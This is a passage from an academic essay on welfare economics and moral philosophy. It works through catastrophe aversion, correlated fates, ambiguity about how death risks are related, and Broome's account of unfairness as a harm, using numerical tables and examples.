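If M is 0.1% per generation and r is 0.9, the planner gives a benefit ten generations from now 35% of the weight of the same benefit today, while a planner who adds up well-being gives it 99%. As M approaches zero, the first planner's discount factor approaches r, not 1, so she discounts heavily even when extinction is very unlikely in any one generation. She would give all generations the same weight if she knew how many there would be. She discounts later generations because they exist only in long histories, where a benefit adds little, while the present generation also exists in short histories, where a benefit adds much more. The product rules that favour shared fates reduce discounting instead.

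### Is dependence on bystanders a fault?

Fleurbaey and Zuber end their paper by using the story of Robinson and Friday to argue against separability. If Friday is the worst off in every state, or in none, a planner who cares about the worst off can ignore him. If he is the worst off only when Robinson doesn't fall, the planner can't ignore him, because his level affects the chances of each possible lowest level. This is a fair description of what maximin implies, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the lowest level should matter so much.

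Full separability requires that a comparison of some risks not depend on the other risks present or on how the two are correlated. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026), which concerns one person's choices between risks of several kinds, states these two demands in a single axiom. When the risks belong to different people, the second demand can't be an independent objection to caring about correlation, because it is the denial that correlation matters. Moving Ann's survival from heads to tails changes only whether it coincides with Bob's, so anyone who thinks the move matters has to consider what happens to Bob.

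The idea that only affected people should have a say gives a reason for the denial. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) requires society to defer to one person when only that person's prospect may differ between two options. It lets people care about correlations among others, but assumes they don't care how their own outcome correlates with anyone else's. On that assumption, Ann is indifferent about the move, and society must be too. An egalitarian can reply that Ann should decide how good the move is for her, but that her judgment doesn't settle whether equality between her and Bob matters.

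A view is harder to defend if it depends on the levels of bystanders whose levels are certain. The product is sensitive to correlation without depending on them, so egalitarians who use maximin or rank weights need a reason other than sensitivity to correlation to hold that whether Robinson may climb depends on Friday's level.

The product has its own difficulty with the dead. As the 2023 discussion paper points out, a planner may not know how well past people fared. Her choice does not affect them, but the weaker axiom does not cover them because she is uncertain of their levels. Usually this does no harm, because Cleopatra's health has nothing to do with whether Robinson falls. But suppose a villager is deciding whether to eat a plant that is equally likely to be harmless, leaving him with 9, or harmful, leaving him with 1. If the plant is new, a planner who uses the geometric mean considers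 the gamble as good as a certain 4. Now suppose that an ancestor also ate the plant, with the same unknown result. The villager's prospect is the same as before, but the planner now considers the gamble as good as a certain 6.25, more than its expected value of 5, because he and his ancestor would either both have 9 or both have 1.

It is hard to believe that the villager has more reason to eat the plant because it may have harmed someone who is already dead. An egalitarian could answer that equality matters only between people who are alive at the same time. But Fleurbaey and colleagues warn that a planner whose ranking is not separable, and who ignores people once they die, will be inconsistent over time. She may make a plan while the ancestor is alive and abandon it after his death, although nothing has changed for anyone the plan affects.

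## Why do other views count one large disaster as worse than many separate deaths?

Airliner crashes and nuclear accidents can kill many people at once. They often cause more public concern than traffic and air pollution, which kill at least as many people in separate incidents. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, suggest that this may be why people resist nuclear power plants but accept coal-fired ones. Surveys that ask people directly about the trade-off between one large disaster and many separate deaths find less support for giving priority to preventing the disaster. A planner who does give it priority ranks the coin cases in the opposite order from an ex post egalitarian. She prefers the case where exactly one of Ann and Bob dies to the one with an even chance that both die.

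### What catastrophe aversion means

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney gave the first formal definition of catastrophe aversion in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). When two policies have the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse planner prefers the one whose possible accident would kill fewer people, even though that accident is more likely. For example, she prefers a 10% chance of ten deaths to a 1% chance of a hundred, and she prefers one certain death to either.

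Keeney's definition covers only accidents of a single size that either happen or don't, so it can't be used to rank ten certain deaths against an even chance of five or fifteen. The broader definition given earlier, which Adler and colleagues also use, covers every spread of the death toll that leaves the average unchanged (a mean-preserving spread).

A planner can satisfy Keeney's condition and still fail the broader one. Suppose she assigns disutilities of 1, 3 and 4.6 to one, two and three deaths. The disutility per death rises from 1 to 1.5 to about 1.53, so she always prefers the smaller accident in Keeney's comparisons. But she would choose an even chance of one death or three, with an average disutility of 2.8, over two certain deaths, with a disutility of 3.

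Both definitions concern the death toll, not the number of accidents. Adler and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Slovic and his co-authors, who asked in 1984 how to weigh one accident that kills N people against N accidents that kill one person each. If the accidents are certain to happen, N people die either way, and a planner who looks only at the toll is indifferent. She considers large accidents worse only because they make the toll less predictable.

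### A concave function of the total

A utilitarian becomes catastrophe-averse with one change to the formula. Let h be a strictly increasing function, and let the value of a policy be

Σₛ πₛ h( Σᵢ uᵢ(s) ).

When outcomes are certain, the transformed functions described earlier still rank them by total well-being. If h is strictly concave, like the square root or the logarithm, a gain in the total adds less value than an equal loss removes. Hammitt and Treich compare this to risk aversion, applied to whole social outcomes.

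We can check that such a planner meets Keeney's condition. Suppose the total is T if everyone lives, each death lowers it by c, and an accident would kill d people. If the expected number of deaths is n, the accident has probability n/d, so the expected loss of value is

(n/d) [h(T) − h(T − dc)].

This equals nc times the average slope of h between T − dc and T. A concave function is steeper at lower totals, so the average slope rises as d increases. A larger accident is therefore worse, even though it is proportionally less likely.

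Consider the case where ten people each face a 10% risk of death and a planner ranks risks by the expected square root of the number of survivors. This value is 3 if a lottery picks one person to die, 2.996 if the risks are independent, and 2.85 if all ten live or die together. The planner considers the last case as bad as 8.1 certain survivors, so she would accept nearly 1.9 expected deaths instead of one to avoid it.

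With a function of this kind, the value of protecting one person depends on what happens to others. Adler and colleagues illustrate this with three people, Joe, Jane and Sally, who each have a well-being of 10 if alive and 5 if dead (the dead benefit from leaving a bequest). In a state with probability 0.25, Joe will die unless a policy saves him. The planner uses the logarithm of their total well-being.

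| In the state where Joe is in danger | Total without the policy | Total with the policy | Value of saving Joe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane and Sally die | 15 | 20 | 0.25 · ln(20/15) = 0.072 |
| Jane and Sally live | 25 | 30 | 0.25 · ln(30/25) = 0.046 |

The policy cuts Joe's risk of death from 25% to zero in both cases, and a plain utilitarian would value it at 1.25 in both. The catastrophe-averse planner values it over 50% more if Jane and Sally would die in the same state than if they would live. An egalitarian who uses the square-root equivalent values it less if they would die (0.37 in the first row) than if they would live (0.46 in the second), because saving Joe makes the three unequal if the others die and equal if they live.

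Adler and colleagues generalise the point in Proposition VI. If h is strictly concave, transformed utilitarianism satisfies both Keeney's condition and the broader one when everyone has the same wealth. So does transformed prioritarianism, which applies h to the sum of g(uᵢ). Cost-benefit analysis, plain utilitarianism and the two untransformed forms of prioritarianism satisfy neither condition.

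The condition about wealth is necessary because h applies to total well-being, not to the number of deaths. Suppose Ann has a well-being of 9 if she lives, Bob has 1 if he lives, and death counts as 0. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, the total is 1, and a planner who uses the square root also values this outcome at 1. She would prefer an even chance that both live or both die, which she values at 1.58, although the number of deaths would then be either zero or two instead of exactly one.

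Hammitt and Treich present a concave h as both necessary and sufficient for catastrophe aversion, while Adler and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient. The weaker claim is safer because, in a fixed group with equal wealth, the only possible totals correspond to whole numbers of deaths, so the shape of h between those totals makes no difference.

In life-and-death cases, a prioritarian planner's attitude to correlation depends on h, not g. She disfavours shared fates if h is concave and favours them if h is convex, as it is in Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent. Giving priority to the worse off is therefore compatible with either attitude.

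With a concave h, how much worse a disaster is than separate deaths also depends on how many people the planner counts. Suppose she takes the square root of a total that includes eight billion people, each of whom adds 1. She then judges a 1/300 chance of a crash that kills 300 people to be worse than one certain death, but only by about a hundred-millionth of a death. Unless h bends very sharply, she has almost no reason to treat an airliner crash differently from separate deaths. The curvature matters when a disaster could kill a large share of everyone counted. The catastrophe-averse product rule from Bommier and Zuber avoids this dependence, because each extra survivor reduces the value of the next by a fixed proportion.

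### Ranks of people and ranks of totals

Economists and philosophers use "rank-dependent" for two kinds of rule that have opposite implications here. The rank-weighted views discussed so far weight people according to how well off they are within an outcome. The other kind weights possible outcomes according to how good their totals are.

Buchak's theory of individual choice, which she uses in her argument from behind the veil, is a rule of this kind. She calls it risk-weighted expected utility. Applied to the number of survivors, it values a policy at

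Σⱼ r( probability that at least j people survive ),

where j runs from one to the size of the population and r is a function that adjusts probabilities. If r(p) = p, the result is the expected number of survivors. If r(p) = p², the planner is risk-averse, because she gives less weight to survivors who live only if things go well. This version has a simple interpretation, since it equals the average of the worse result from two independent tries at the same gamble.

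In the coin case with r(p) = p², if both people live or die together, there is a 50% chance of at least one survivor and a 50% chance of two, so the value is ¼ + ¼ = ½. If exactly one person is certain to survive, those chances are 100% and 0%, so the value is 1 + 0 = 1.

| What the planner weights | Shared fate | Split fates |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of people (¾ on the worse off, ¼ on the better off) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
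| Ranks of possible totals (r(p) = p²) | 0.5 | 1 |

A planner who weights people still prefers shared fate, as before. One who weights totals prefers split fates, because they guarantee a survivor. A planner who used both weights, as in Nebel's ex post version, would be indifferent in this case. The preference for split fates also depends on the planner who weights totals being risk-averse. If her r(p) were the square root of p, shared fate would be worth 1.41, and she would prefer it.

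For the ten people at 10% risk, the values in certain survivors are 9 for the lottery, 8.5 for independent risks and 8.1 for shared fate. The planner who took the square root of the total also valued shared fate at 8.1, but she valued independent risks at 8.97, almost as highly as the lottery.

The two kinds of caution also treat safe people differently. Under the weights on totals, people who are certain to survive add the same amount to every option, so they never affect the ranking. The crash with a 1/300 chance of killing 300 people counts as almost two deaths, whether the planner includes eight billion safe people or none. But other people's risks do affect how much the crash counts. If yearly deaths from unrelated causes already vary around their average by a thousand or so, the same crash counts as only about 1.08 deaths, because it seldom determines whether a year is a bad one. Under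 these weights, the planner also no longer maximises the expected value of outcomes, so she can violate the sure-thing principle.

### Why be cautious about the total?

People usually avoid financial risk because extra money is worth less to them the more they have. This reason doesn't carry over to total well-being, which already measures how good things are for people. Ann's life is as good for her whether ten other people survive or ten million do. People's caution about their own lives isn't a reason to avoid risk in total well-being either, because Hammitt and Treich measure well-being on a scale whose expected value ranks risks as each person does. The scale therefore already reflects that caution before the planner applies h.

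When life and death are the only possible outcomes, people's attitudes to risk don't matter, because a higher chance of survival is better for anyone, however cautious they are. Yet a catastrophe-averse planner may choose a lower chance for everybody. In the earlier lifeboat case, a utilitarian lets all four passengers aboard, instead of saving two by lot, if the boat has more than a 50% chance of staying afloat. The egalitarian who used the square-root equivalent required only 25%. A planner who takes the square root of the number of survivors requires 71%, and so does one who weights totals with r(p) = p². If the chance is 70%, both of these planners draw lots, although letting everyone aboard would raise each passenger's chance of survival from 50% to 70% and the expected number of survivors from 2 to 2.8.

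Both the egalitarian and the catastrophe-averse planner override the passengers' wishes, but only the egalitarian can explain this by pointing to the inequality between those who live and those who die. Suppose the four passengers could all have a certain well-being of ½, or share a gamble with a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 0. Everyone is equal whatever happens, and the gamble gives each of them a higher expectation, so the egalitarian would accept it. The planner who takes the square root of total well-being rejects it, because its expected value is 1.2, compared with 1.41 for the certain option. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information doesn't help her, because the passengers' interests would not conflict once they knew the result of the gamble.

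Adler and colleagues acknowledge that transformed functions can violate the Pareto principle, but only when the planner is uncertain about the outcome. They think a violation under certainty would be especially problematic. A defender of catastrophe aversion could add that ex post prioritarians also override people's expectations about a shared gamble. But prioritarians do this because they give extra weight to anyone who ends up badly off, and that reason doesn't apply when everyone's prospects stay the same. The catastrophe-averse planner goes further by preferring split fates to a shared fate for Ann and Bob, although neither has any reason to care.

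A different defence draws on Buchak's theory that a rational person may care about how bad the worst possibilities are, as well as about the average. Perhaps a planner may take the same attitude to the total. But when Ann is cautious about her own life, she bears both the downside of the caution and the risk it reduces. Nobody experiences the total, and a planner who keeps it from falling too low may do so by lowering every individual's chances.

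The planner might instead think that a group, such as a family, a language or a species, has value beyond the well-being of its members. Suppose she adds a bonus B if anyone survives. Then f(k) is zero when nobody survives and k + B otherwise. This function is concave, so she prefers split fates to shared fate for Ann and Bob. If Cara is certain to live, however, the group survives whatever happens to Ann and Bob, and the planner is neutral between the two. The group's value is a good reason to fear losing everyone, but it doesn't support a general aversion to large death tolls. The harms that a disaster causes to people outside the group at risk don't support one either, and they belong in a fuller table of outcomes.

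### Keeney's conflict

Keeney also showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with equalising people's risks when those risks are independent. Suppose Bob is certain to die and Ann is safe, so exactly one person dies. If separate coin tosses decide their fates instead, each faces a ½ risk of death, but there is now a ¼ chance that both die and a ¼ chance that neither does.

The same thing happens for any two unequal risks. If Bob's risk is p and Ann's is a smaller number q, both die with probability pq. Moving an amount of risk δ from Bob to Ann changes this probability to

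(p − δ)(q + δ) = pq + δ(p − q − δ).

The added term is positive whenever the transfer narrows the gap between the two people's risks. Since the expected toll doesn't change, the probability that neither dies rises by the same amount. Other people's independent risks don't affect the conclusion, because they add the same random number of deaths before and after the transfer.

Hammitt and Treich compare a population of N people who each face an independent 1/N risk of death with one in which two people each face a risk of ½ and everyone else is safe. The expected number of deaths is one in both. If N is ten, there is a 7% chance that three or more people die when the risk is spread equally, whereas at most two can die when it is concentrated on two people.

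A catastrophe-averse planner therefore tends to help people who are already fairly safe. Suppose Ann has a 50% risk of death and Bob has an independent 10% risk, and the planner values each outcome by the square root of the number of survivors. Reducing Bob's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 1.5 times as much to her as reducing Ann's by the same amount. This is because saving one person adds more value if the other dies, and Ann is more likely to die than Bob. Adler and colleagues prove that every strictly concave h has this effect when risks are independent and wealth is equal. A convex h makes the planner give priority to the person in more danger.

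### Why equal risks don't require correlated fates

Ex ante prioritarians don't favour catastrophes, as the earlier example of two people with 10% risks showed. Keeney's conflict may seem to imply that they do, because they want equal risks. The following table compares them with planners who do care about the spread of deaths. In each column, 1 means alive and 0 means dead, and k is the number of survivors.

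| Policy | Ex ante prioritarian (square root) | Expected √k | Expected k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob certain to die | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal chances, split fates | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal chances, independent | 1.41 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Equal chances, shared fate | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2 |

The ex ante prioritarian accepts the wider spread in the number of deaths under independent risks only as a side effect of equal chances. Split fates would give her equal chances without that spread. Adler and colleagues therefore describe ex ante prioritarianism and cost-benefit analysis as prone to catastrophe when risks are independent, but not in general.

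Keeney's own planner instead maximises the expected value of a function of the number of deaths. Keeney proved that this function must be risk-seeking if the planner is to prefer more equal independent risks. The last column shows an example. This planner prefers independent risks to Bob's certain death because she likes the spread in the number of deaths. She considers split fates no better than Bob's certain death, even though they give Ann and Bob equal chances.

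*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) restates Keeney's conflict as a choice between the certain death of one person out of N, not yet identified, and an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. If the victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk is 1/N under both options, so an ex ante prioritarian would be indifferent. In that case, the choice tests people's attitudes to correlation, not how much they care about equal risks.

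### When risks are not independent

Bernard and colleagues point out that the risks in hurricanes, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents are rarely independent. They work out when Keeney's conflict still arises. In their main example, two people face independent risks of death of ½ and ¼, and a policy changes both risks to ⅜. How the policy affects the number of deaths depends on how the new risks are related.

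| Risks of death | Relation between them | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ¼ | Independent | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| ⅜ each | Never both die | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| ⅜ each | Correlation of −0.07 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| ⅜ each | Independent | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| ⅜ each | Shared fate | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

If the two people can never die together, the policy makes their risks equal and the death toll less spread out, so the conflict disappears. At a correlation of about −0.07, the policy leaves the probability of each death toll unchanged. At any higher correlation, the conflict returns. Bernard and colleagues derive this threshold for any two risks and any transfer. They also prove that equalising two people's risks always makes the death toll more spread out if the correlation between the risks stays the same or rises.

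A policy can change both at once. Their example is a better navigation system for cars, which might narrow the gap in risk between good and bad drivers, but a fault in its software could cause accidents in every car on the same day.

With more than two people, correlations between pairs don't determine the distribution of the death toll, as the two-coin arrangement showed. In one of Bernard and colleagues' cases, a policy changes three people's risks of death from 75%, 25% and 50% to 50% each, and every pair of risks is uncorrelated both before and after the change. Before it, all three die with probability ⅛. Afterwards, the toll has the same distribution as in the two-coin arrangement, so all three can never die together, but the variance of the toll rises from 0.625 to 0.75. A planner who judges by variance would oppose the change, while one who fears only the loss of all three would support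 it.

Keeney's result carries over to larger groups if the transfer does not change how other people's risks are related and if, after the transfer, the correlation between the two people's risks is above the threshold for a pair. But if a policy also changes how the risks of many bystanders are related, this can outweigh any effect on the two people whose risks it equalises.

### When nobody knows how risks are related

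A planner may know each person's risk without knowing how the risks depend on each other. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three buildings in an earthquake zone. The planner can protect two of them completely and leave the third to collapse, or give each of them a ⅔ chance of standing. The expected number of collapses is one in both cases. If she protects two, exactly one building will collapse. If she protects all three equally, the number of collapses depends on the ground beneath them and where the earthquake strikes. It might be certain that exactly one collapses, or there might be a ⅓ chance that all three do.

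Economists use the term "ambiguity" for this kind of uncertainty, in which even the probabilities are unknown. Blanchet and colleagues measure it by the set of all distributions of the death toll that are compatible with the individual risks. They prove that one allocation has more equal risks than another if and only if its set contains the other's. For example, if two people face risks of 1 and 0, exactly one will die, but if each faces a risk of ½, the chance that both die can be anything from 0 to ½, and the chance that neither dies is the same.

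Part of the proof starts with any pattern of unequal risks and uses a lottery to decide who faces which risk. The lottery makes people's chances more equal but doesn't change how many people die, so any toll that can result from unequal risks can also result from more equal ones. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob is the one certain to die gives split fates. Equal risks also allow patterns that unequal risks rule out, in which more people die together.

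This differs from Keeney's result, which assumed independence. When risks are independent, making them more equal always spreads out the death toll more, but the converse doesn't always hold. Blanchet and colleagues compare risks of death of ½, ½ and 0 with risks of ⅗, ⅕ and ⅕. By their definition, neither set is more equal than the other, but if the risks are independent, the second set gives a more spread-out toll.

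More ambiguity is bad for some planners and harmless for others. In Blanchet and colleagues' numerical example, three people start with risks of death of 10%, 50% and 90%, and a series of transfers brings all three to 50%. If the harm of an outcome is the square of the number of deaths, the expected harm stays at 2.5 in the best case and rises from 2.9 to 4.5 in the worst. A planner who prepares for the worst will oppose the transfers. But if she minds only whether any building collapses, equal protection in the earthquake example can't hurt her, because a collapse is certain with two buildings protected and has a probability between ⅓ and 1 with equal protection.

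Blanchet and colleagues also consider planners who take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. A planner of this kind always favours more equal risks if and only if she gives all the weight to the best case or her value function is convex in the number of deaths. She always avoids ambiguity about the number of deaths if and only if she gives all the weight to the worst case or her value function is concave.

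These results allow for every possible way the risks could be related. Planners usually know something about how the risks are related, for instance that neighbouring buildings tend to collapse together. Blanchet and colleagues leave to future work how such partial knowledge changes the conflict.

Ambiguity of this kind matters only to planners who are sensitive to correlation. If one person lives in each building, a utilitarian is indifferent between the two plans, because the expected number of deaths is one however the collapses are related. An ex ante prioritarian who uses the square root prefers equal protection, by 2.45 to 2, whether or not the buildings would collapse together.

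## Is ending up worse off than others itself a harm?

So far, we have assumed that Bob's well-being is 0 if he dies, whether or not Ann survives. John Broome's account of equality gives a reason to doubt this assumption. If it is unfair that Bob dies while Ann lives, and if unfairness harms the person who suffers it, then his death is worse for him when she lives. Shared fate and split fates would then give people different prospects, and even a utilitarian could prefer shared fate.

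### Good instead of preferences

*Weighing goods* (Broome 1991) applies methods that economists developed for preferences to what is good for people, which may or may not depend on what they prefer. Its principle of personal good is the version of the ex ante Pareto principle used so far, which compares policies by how good they are for each person.

Economists usually state the Pareto principle in terms of preferences instead. Broome thinks this version is false and calls it "an ill-begotten hybrid", because it derives what is good overall from what people prefer. If Ann prefers a policy only because she has misjudged its risks, her preference does not make the policy better for her or for anyone else.

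Broome makes the same change to Harsanyi's theorem. As he explains in *General and Personal Good*, Harsanyi assumed that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of their preferences, and Broome's version does without any such assumption. Philosophers call this version the interpersonal addition theorem. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, keeps Harsanyi's three premises but states them in terms of what is better for each person and what is better overall. The overall value of a prospect or outcome x is again a sum,

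v(x) = u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x),

where uᵢ represents what is better for person i. Each prospect comes with its probabilities attached, so the trouble that arises when people disagree about probabilities does not come up.

Harsanyi took the utilities to measure well-being, which makes the sum utilitarian. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that one good hour for certain is no better for someone than an even chance of two good hours or none. If risk to well-being is itself bad for a person, each person's utility is a concave function of their well-being, and the theorem leads to prioritarianism instead. Inequality between people is then exactly as bad as risk is for one person.

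An ex post prioritarian who takes this route does not override anyone's interests, because the gamble she rejects on Ann's behalf is worse for Ann. But she needs a way to measure well-being that does not depend on how much it counts in evaluating people's own gambles. Wlodek Rabinowicz argues in *Prioritarianism for prospects* that prioritarians should accept Bernoulli's hypothesis and reject the principle of personal good for uncertain prospects.

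This disagreement doesn't affect whether the evaluation is sensitive to correlation if each person's term depends only on whether that person survives, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, because x stands for the whole outcome. Broome adds that what is better for Ann depends only on Ann's well-being. That is hard to deny, but her well-being might depend on what happens to Bob.

### Unfairness to the person who dies

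In Broome's theory, fairness concerns people's claims. A claim is, roughly, a reason to give someone a good that is owed to them. *Treating Broome Fairly* states the theory for equally strong claims as a single principle, that equal claims require equal treatment. More generally, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Broome says this idea explains why lotteries are fair and led him to his account of the value of equality.

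Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a place in a lifeboat. Their treatment is completely fair if both get a place or if neither does. If only Ann gets one, it is unfair to Bob.

Broome moves from unfairness to harm in his reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin imagines saints who are better off than sinners until the sinners' lives improve so much that they overtake the saints, whose own lives stay the same. Temkin thinks this change may be for the worse even though it is worse for nobody. Broome agrees, but only because he thinks it is worse for the saints, who deserve to be better off than the sinners. He writes, "To suffer an injustice is bad for you."

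We can apply this to the coin example by subtracting 0.2 from the well-being of anyone who dies while the other person lives.

| Policy | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected well-being (Ann, Bob) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Split fates | 1, −0.2 | −0.2, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bob certain to die | 1, −0.2 | 1, −0.2 | 1, −0.2 | 0.8 |

Ann and Bob each have the same chance of survival under the first two policies, but each person's prospects of well-being now differ between the two. Shared fate is better for each of them, so the principle of personal good now requires the planner to prefer it. She still adds up well-being and is still neutral between policies that give everyone the same prospects of well-being. Her sensitivity to who dies with whom comes entirely from how she describes well-being.

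For zero, one and two survivors, f is now 0, 0.8 and 2, which is convex. With a harm of ⅓ instead of 0.2, the values would be twice those of the rank-weighted rule with weights of ⅔ and ⅓. With a harm of ½, they would be twice those of the square-root equivalent. In this example, we therefore can't tell from a planner's choices whether she is an egalitarian or a utilitarian who counts unfairness as a harm.

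The table gives split fates and Bob's certain death the same total, but Broome's view of lotteries allows a planner to distinguish them. An equal chance partly satisfies an equal claim, so Bob may suffer a greater unfairness if he never had a chance. If that harm is 0.3, the total for his certain death falls to 0.7. The planner then ranks the three policies in the same order as the hybrid of ex ante and ex post views and, unlike Diamond, keeps expected utility for society. But her description of an outcome has to include how it came about as well as who survived.

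The disagreement between Teresa and the two boys' guardians might disappear in the same way. The second medicine gave each boy an even chance of 1 or 0.65, and the first gave both 0.8. If the unfairness itself harms the boy who fares worse by an additional amount of more than 0.05, each boy's expected well-being under the second medicine falls below 0.8. Each guardian should then prefer the first medicine for his or her boy's sake.

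### How large can the harm be?

A fixed harm of 0.2 gives absurd results in larger groups. Suppose ten people are in danger, and everyone who dies loses 0.2 if anybody survives. If all ten die, the total is 0. If one survives, the total is 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8, so a utilitarian would have to judge saving one person worse than saving nobody.

It is more plausible that the harm depends on how many people fare better. Let each person who dies lose c times the share of the group that survives. With k survivors out of n, the total is

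f(k) = k − c·k(n − k)/n.

This function is convex for any positive c, and each extra survivor still raises the total as long as c is at most 1. When c is 1, f(k) is k²/n, which is n times the value that the square-root equivalent and the Gini-based function each give. All three planners therefore rank life-and-death policies for a fixed group the same way.

They therefore agree about the lifeboat for four as well. A utilitarian with c equal to 1 would let everyone aboard at a 30% chance of staying afloat instead of saving two by lot. She could now say that this is better for each passenger, because the crowded boat has an expected value of 0.3 for each of them, while drawing lots gives a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of −0.5, for an expected value of 0.25. But a passenger who thinks only of himself would surely rather have the 50% chance of survival. If he is right about his own interests,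 the harm of unfairness must be far smaller than c = 1 implies.

### Does the principle become empty?

Temkin discusses a more general slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. He observes that its defenders can protect it from any counterexample by adding moral ideals, such as equality or justice, to the list of things that are good for people. Whenever one of these ideals suffers, they can then say that someone is worse off. But this robs the slogan "of its teeth", because nobody can use it against an ideal without first showing that the ideal doesn't belong on the list.

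The principle of personal good is open to the same objection. If well-being depends only on a person's own fate, the principle rules out any preference between shared fate and split fates. Once well-being also depends on other people's fates, the principle permits either preference, depending on what the planner counts as a harm. A catastrophe-averse planner could subtract 0.2 from each person who dies when the other dies too. Shared fate would then be worth 0.8 in total and split fates 1, the reverse of the egalitarian's result. The principle also no longer settles whether a simple rescue is an improvement. If Bob is sure to die, saving Ann is good for her but bad for Bob, who now suffers an unfairness.

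Still, the principle has some content. An egalitarian who counts the harm as part of Bob's well-being has to accept that Bob has a self-interested reason to avoid it. If the harm is 0.2, a shared fate with a 41% chance of survival is better for each person than split fates with a 50% chance. Most people would probably not give up nine percentage points of their chance of survival to avoid ending up worse off than someone else, which suggests either that the harm is much smaller or that the inequality is bad without harming anyone in particular.

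Temkin's second example separates these possibilities. Suppose the saints' lives improve along with the sinners' lives, by enough to outweigh any harm from the injustice. Everyone is better off on balance, so the principle of personal good implies that the change is an improvement. Temkin still thinks the change is for the worse, because sinners fare better than saints. In the coin example, raising the survivor's well-being under split fates to 1.2 brings each person's expectation back to 0.5. A planner who accepts Broome's principle and Bernoulli's hypothesis must then be indifferent. If she still prefers shared fate because of the inequality, she is either counting the harm twice or treating inequality as bad beyond what it does to Ann and Bob.

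Broome restricts redescription differently, by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could justify a preference between them. Bob's death with Ann alive and his death with Ann dead count as different outcomes for Bob only if there is some reason to think one is worse for him. This rules out harms that a planner invents to make her choices fit the axioms, but we need moral argument to establish which harms are real.

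Merely calling an inequality unfair does not supply that argument. Hausman (2014) imagines two people on a pleasant hike, where the happier one happens to glimpse an eagle. Someone who values equality for its own sake thinks it would have been better if the less happy hiker had seen it. Hausman points out that calling the outcome "comparatively unfair" does not explain why, if the phrase just means unequal. Broome's theory gives "unfair" a separate meaning, based on claims, but neither hiker seems to have a claim to see an eagle, so on that theory the inequality is not unfair and there is no harm to subtract.

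### Can a comparison harm the dead?

Temkin also doubts that injustice must harm its victims. Suppose the saints live in one heaven and the sinners in a better one, and the saints never learn that the sinners exist. The saints' lives go just as they would have otherwise. Temkin finds it hard to believe that the injustice makes them worse off in any meaningful way, though he thinks it is as serious as before.

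Bob's case is harder still, since he is dead by the time the comparison with Ann is complete. If only experiences affect well-being, her survival can't harm him unless he learns of it before he dies. But if fair treatment is good for people whether or not they notice it, one can say that Bob's life as a whole went worse because he received less than his due. The numbers in the tables measure lifetime well-being, so we need not suppose that Bob suffers anything after his death.

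But the timing matters. If a skipper gives the last place to Ann when Bob has an equal claim, Bob suffers the unfair treatment while he is alive. Suppose that Bob dies in a storm on Monday and Ann faces a separate storm on Friday. The formula subtracts 0.2 from Bob's well-being if Ann survives, but not if she drowns. It is hard to see how Friday's weather could make Bob's life better or worse, and nobody has denied him anything he was owed. The account is therefore most convincing when someone is distributing protection among living people with claims to it, and least convincing when chance alone decides who dies.

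An egalitarian who also objects to inequality in the second case can follow Temkin and say that an outcome may be worse without being worse for anyone. She then leaves Bob's well-being at 0 and rejects the principle of personal good. Her preference for shared fate again comes from the function she uses to combine people's well-being.

### Broome and Fleurbaey on priority and equality

Whether a view counts as egalitarian or prioritarian also depends on where the comparison enters. Derek Parfit, who named the priority view, distinguished the two by whether they hold that inequality is bad in itself. Broome proposes a formal criterion in a 2015 reply to Fleurbaey's paper "Equality versus priority". Among views that value equality, those that rank distributions by an additively separable function are prioritarian, and the rest are egalitarian. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome gives a slightly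 broader test, under which such a view is prioritarian if its ranking for any group of people is independent of how everyone else fares. Leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, therefore counts as prioritarian, although no value function represents it.

Fleurbaey doubts that the distinction between egalitarianism and prioritarianism is so important. He separates people's reasons for ranking distributions from the rankings themselves, and argues that someone can care about equality and still have a separable ranking. Broome concedes part of this, noting, as Fleurbaey does, that we can write any value function as total well-being minus a remainder and treat the remainder as the badness of inequality. For example, if value is the sum of the square roots of people's well-being, levels of 9 and 1 have a total of 10 and a value of 4, so the remainder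 is 6. If the better-off person drops to 1, the remainder falls to 0. So even prioritarians can describe levelling down as an improvement in one respect.

That remainder is an odd measure of inequality because it is 12 even when both people have 9. A better measure is the gap between average well-being and the equally distributed equivalent, which is zero whenever people are equal and 1 when their levels are 9 and 1. Levelling down also reduces this gap, so the point still holds.

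By Broome's criterion, the square-root equivalent and the sum of square roots are both prioritarian, because they rank riskless distributions identically, but only the square-root equivalent favours shared fates. So Fleurbaey is right that an egalitarian can rank riskless outcomes separably. To predict that egalitarian's attitude to correlation, we have to apply Broome's criterion to the function whose expectation she maximises.

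The answer also depends on the function's inputs. The utilitarian who subtracts 0.2 for unfairness uses a function that is additive in well-being but not in survival, since the first survivor adds 0.8 and the second adds 1.2.

### Bereavement and lost support

Grief changes people's prospects in the same way, without any dispute about fairness or the dead. If exactly one of Ann and Bob will die, and grief lowers the survivor's well-being by 0.2, each again has an expected well-being of 0.4, as when the person who died bore the harm.

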